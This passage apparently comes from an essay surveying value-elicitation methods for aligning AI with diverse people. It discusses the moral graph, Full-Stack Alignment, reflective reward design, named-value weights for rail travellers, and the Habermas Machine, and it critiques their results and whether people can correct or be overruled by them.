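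When most participants agreed that one value was wiser than another, the researchers drew an arrow between them. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. If one participant says A improves on B, and another says D improves on A, D gets some of the credit for improving on B. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then following the recommendations.

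The researchers hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone appointing experts. In the 60 conversations where participants said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22%. As the researchers added more participants' comparisons, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The result is promising but concerns only one value on one topic.

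Asked after the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. These figures are less impressive given that participants had approved their own cards, and that the fairness question showed them only their own value and two of its neighbours. None of them had seen how an AI system trained on the graph would behave, because Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained one.

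The designers' influence is greatest in the stories. GPT-4 picked pairs of values in which one might be a wiser version of the other, then wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to write an equally good story for the opposite change and see how many people endorse that too.

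The interviews also turn disagreements about what is right into descriptions of how to help. A participant who begins with "abortion is murder" may end with a card about finding the girl a wise mentor. The participant may recognise herself in that card, and those who began with ideological statements felt just as well represented as the others. But the card no longer mentions her belief that abortion is wrong, and a chatbot could follow it perfectly while helping the girl arrange an abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts of values are illusory and disappear once people look past their slogans. In this case, the interview may have left the conflict out instead of resolving it.

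### Deciding what counts as a value

Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord later defended this approach more generally with Zhi-Xuan and many others in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that a preference ranking records what someone chose but not why. A ranking that puts career before family looks the same whether the person chose out of ambition or under social pressure. Written principles instead admit too much, because any sentence can count as a value, including a political slogan.

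"Full-Stack Alignment" argues that developers should use "thick models of value", which give values a definite structure and record how they support one another. It compares these models to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without telling anyone what to say. A system with such a model might recognise that a user who asks about her health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. "Full-stack" refers to the institutions around the system. A platform measures a user's wish for meaningful connection as "daily active users", and its investors measure it as "quarterly revenue", so a better model of her values would achieve little if the company still measured only clicks.

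But a rule about what counts as a value excludes more than a grammar does. Edelman and colleagues want to separate what most people would recognise as values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. Joe's fondness for cake looks like a taste. He could reply that he values small pleasures, and a designer would have to decide whether to believe him.

Edelman and colleagues don't claim to avoid such decisions. They argue in a footnote that nobody can learn what people value without a theory of values, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, an interviewer has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant. They conclude that designers should state their theory openly, which is good advice. They therefore concede that a designer needs a view of what values are,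 even if the designer can do without a claim about what a particular person wants. They describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical".

### A reward model for one person

Interviews can also produce a separate reward model for each person. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 21 people who judged whether a simulated apple picker was behaving respectfully. The picker and three other figures each owned a quarter of a small grid of orchards. Participants watched examples and explained their judgments. A language model then guessed which features they were using, such as whether the picker stayed in its own quarter, and suggested others they might consider. Participants could accept or reject these features and revise their view.

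The system next looked for the example it was least sure about. If *p* is the probability that it gives to "respectful" and 1 − *p* the probability of "disrespectful", its uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - |p - (1-p)|$$

which is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the system is certain. It asked about that example, then used the whole conversation to judge new ones. The participants also labelled 50 scenarios themselves, which gave the researchers something to check the system against. Another nine people went through the same process with dilemmas in which a driverless car must choose whom to hit.

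| Method | Orchard: matched the person's labels | Car: matched the person's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Similar examples and explanations, no dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The orchard figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score about 50%. Participants used 12 different features to define respect, and only one pair used the same set. A pooled model learned nothing useful, although it had 21 times as much data as each individual model. With the car, people agreed more and pooling worked well. There, thirty plain labels predicted a person's judgments better than a conversation about six examples, so the dialogue is most useful when people differ and have little time.

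It is less clear that the dialogue uncovered values people already had. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect. They labelled the 50 scenarios after the dialogue, so some of the system's success may come from predicting judgments it had influenced. Blair and colleagues think reflection helped people construct their preferences, and they may well be right. But a system that talked people into its own definition would also score well. Labels collected before the dialogue, or a month later, would help distinguish these explanations.

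### Three values for a train journey

A designer can also name the values in advance and learn only how much each person cares about them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used data from 388 Swiss rail travellers who had each made nine choices between two routes. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices, namely saving time, saving money and comfort. A route's score for a traveller is then

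$$w_{\text{time}}A_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{cost}}A_{\text{cost}} + w_{\text{comfort}}A_{\text{comfort}}$$

where each *A* measures how well the route serves a value, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The method, adapted from the one Chakraborty and colleagues used for their worst-off rule, sorts travellers into groups with similar weights. With three groups, the average results over ten runs were:

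| Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The groups make sense, even though the method hadn't used any information about the purpose of the trip. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time but only 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers were over-represented in the group that cared about cost.

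A traveller could read her weights and object to them, which she couldn't do with an ordinary reward model. But the labels can mislead her. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues counted a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the choices, each route had only one of these advantages, so which one counted as more comfortable was left for the model to learn. When they fitted a single set of weights to everybody, comfort got 99% of the weight. They suspect that the model learned a version of comfort that accounted for choices the other two values couldn't explain. If so, the "comfort" weight would partly reflect other reasons for choosing a train.

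Using named values also made the model less accurate. The three groups together matched 84.5% of choices, and a single set of weights matched 80.7%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with no named values matched about 96%, though some of that may come from fitting quirks of the sample. The researchers think travellers' preferences are too complicated for three simple values and a weighted sum. A designer can accept lower accuracy to get a model that people can understand, but has to remember that it leaves out some of what users wanted.

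*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's method to sequences of decisions. The method again starts from a list of values that someone has already identified. The researchers evaluated it on simulated firefighters and drivers, which can't point out that the list omits something a real driver might value, such as the view from a coast road.

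### A machine that drafts common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system for finding a statement that a group can endorse, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to choose the most promising drafts, which the members then rank themselves. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it.

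More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together. The researchers obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

The model that predicts rankings is a reward model, so the Habermas Machine relies on preference learning. But its predictions only determine which drafts people see. If the system misjudges someone's views, she can rank its drafts low and explain what is wrong with them a few minutes later.

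A 56% preference is a modest lead, and people may prefer a statement because it is well written. The members also never talk to one another, so they miss much of an ordinary discussion, such as having to answer someone who disagrees. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could converge on a false statement. The organisers choose the question. The search for common ground can also favour a vague statement over an accurate record of disagreement.

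### Seeing, correcting and overruling

A person's position under these proposals depends on whether she can see what a system has inferred about her, whether she can correct it, and who can overrule her:

| Proposal | Can she see the inference? | Can she correct it? | Who can overrule her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More opportunity | There is none to see | She can choose something else | Nobody, but someone sets the menu and the default |
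| Negotiated standards | She can see the rules, but perhaps not the assistant's guesses about her | Only through renegotiation, if she has a seat | The other parties, especially those who can do without a deal |
| Moral graph | Yes, on her card | Yes, before the comparisons | Participants who find another value wiser |
| Reflective dialogue | Partly, in the system's guesses about her reasons | Yes, during the dialogue | The finished model, when it judges a new case differently |
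| Named values | Yes, as weights | The tested method gives her no direct way | The designers, who wrote the list |
| Habermas Machine | She sees the drafts but not her predicted rankings | Yes, by ranking and criticising drafts | The rest of the group |

Users' ability to correct an inference is most valuable when their corrections are independent of the system. Someone who edits a card after a chatbot has interviewed her, or accepts a definition of respect that a model suggested, has exercised some control, but the system may also have led her. A designer could check by asking her again later, without the chatbot. None of these proposals requires this check, though it would take very little effort.

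It also matters how the system treats someone who is overruled. A participant whose value loses in the moral graph learns that others consider it less wise. Rousseau's outvoted citizen similarly learns that she was mistaken, but the participant can also see the winning value and the story that persuaded people. Most participants thought this fair. For those who don't, a negotiated rule has the advantage of not depending on a judgment about their wisdom. If an assistant refuses to write a threatening letter because users and their neighbours have agreed that it shouldn't, the user can argue that the rule is unfair or that she had no part in making it, without first having to prove that she really wants the letter.
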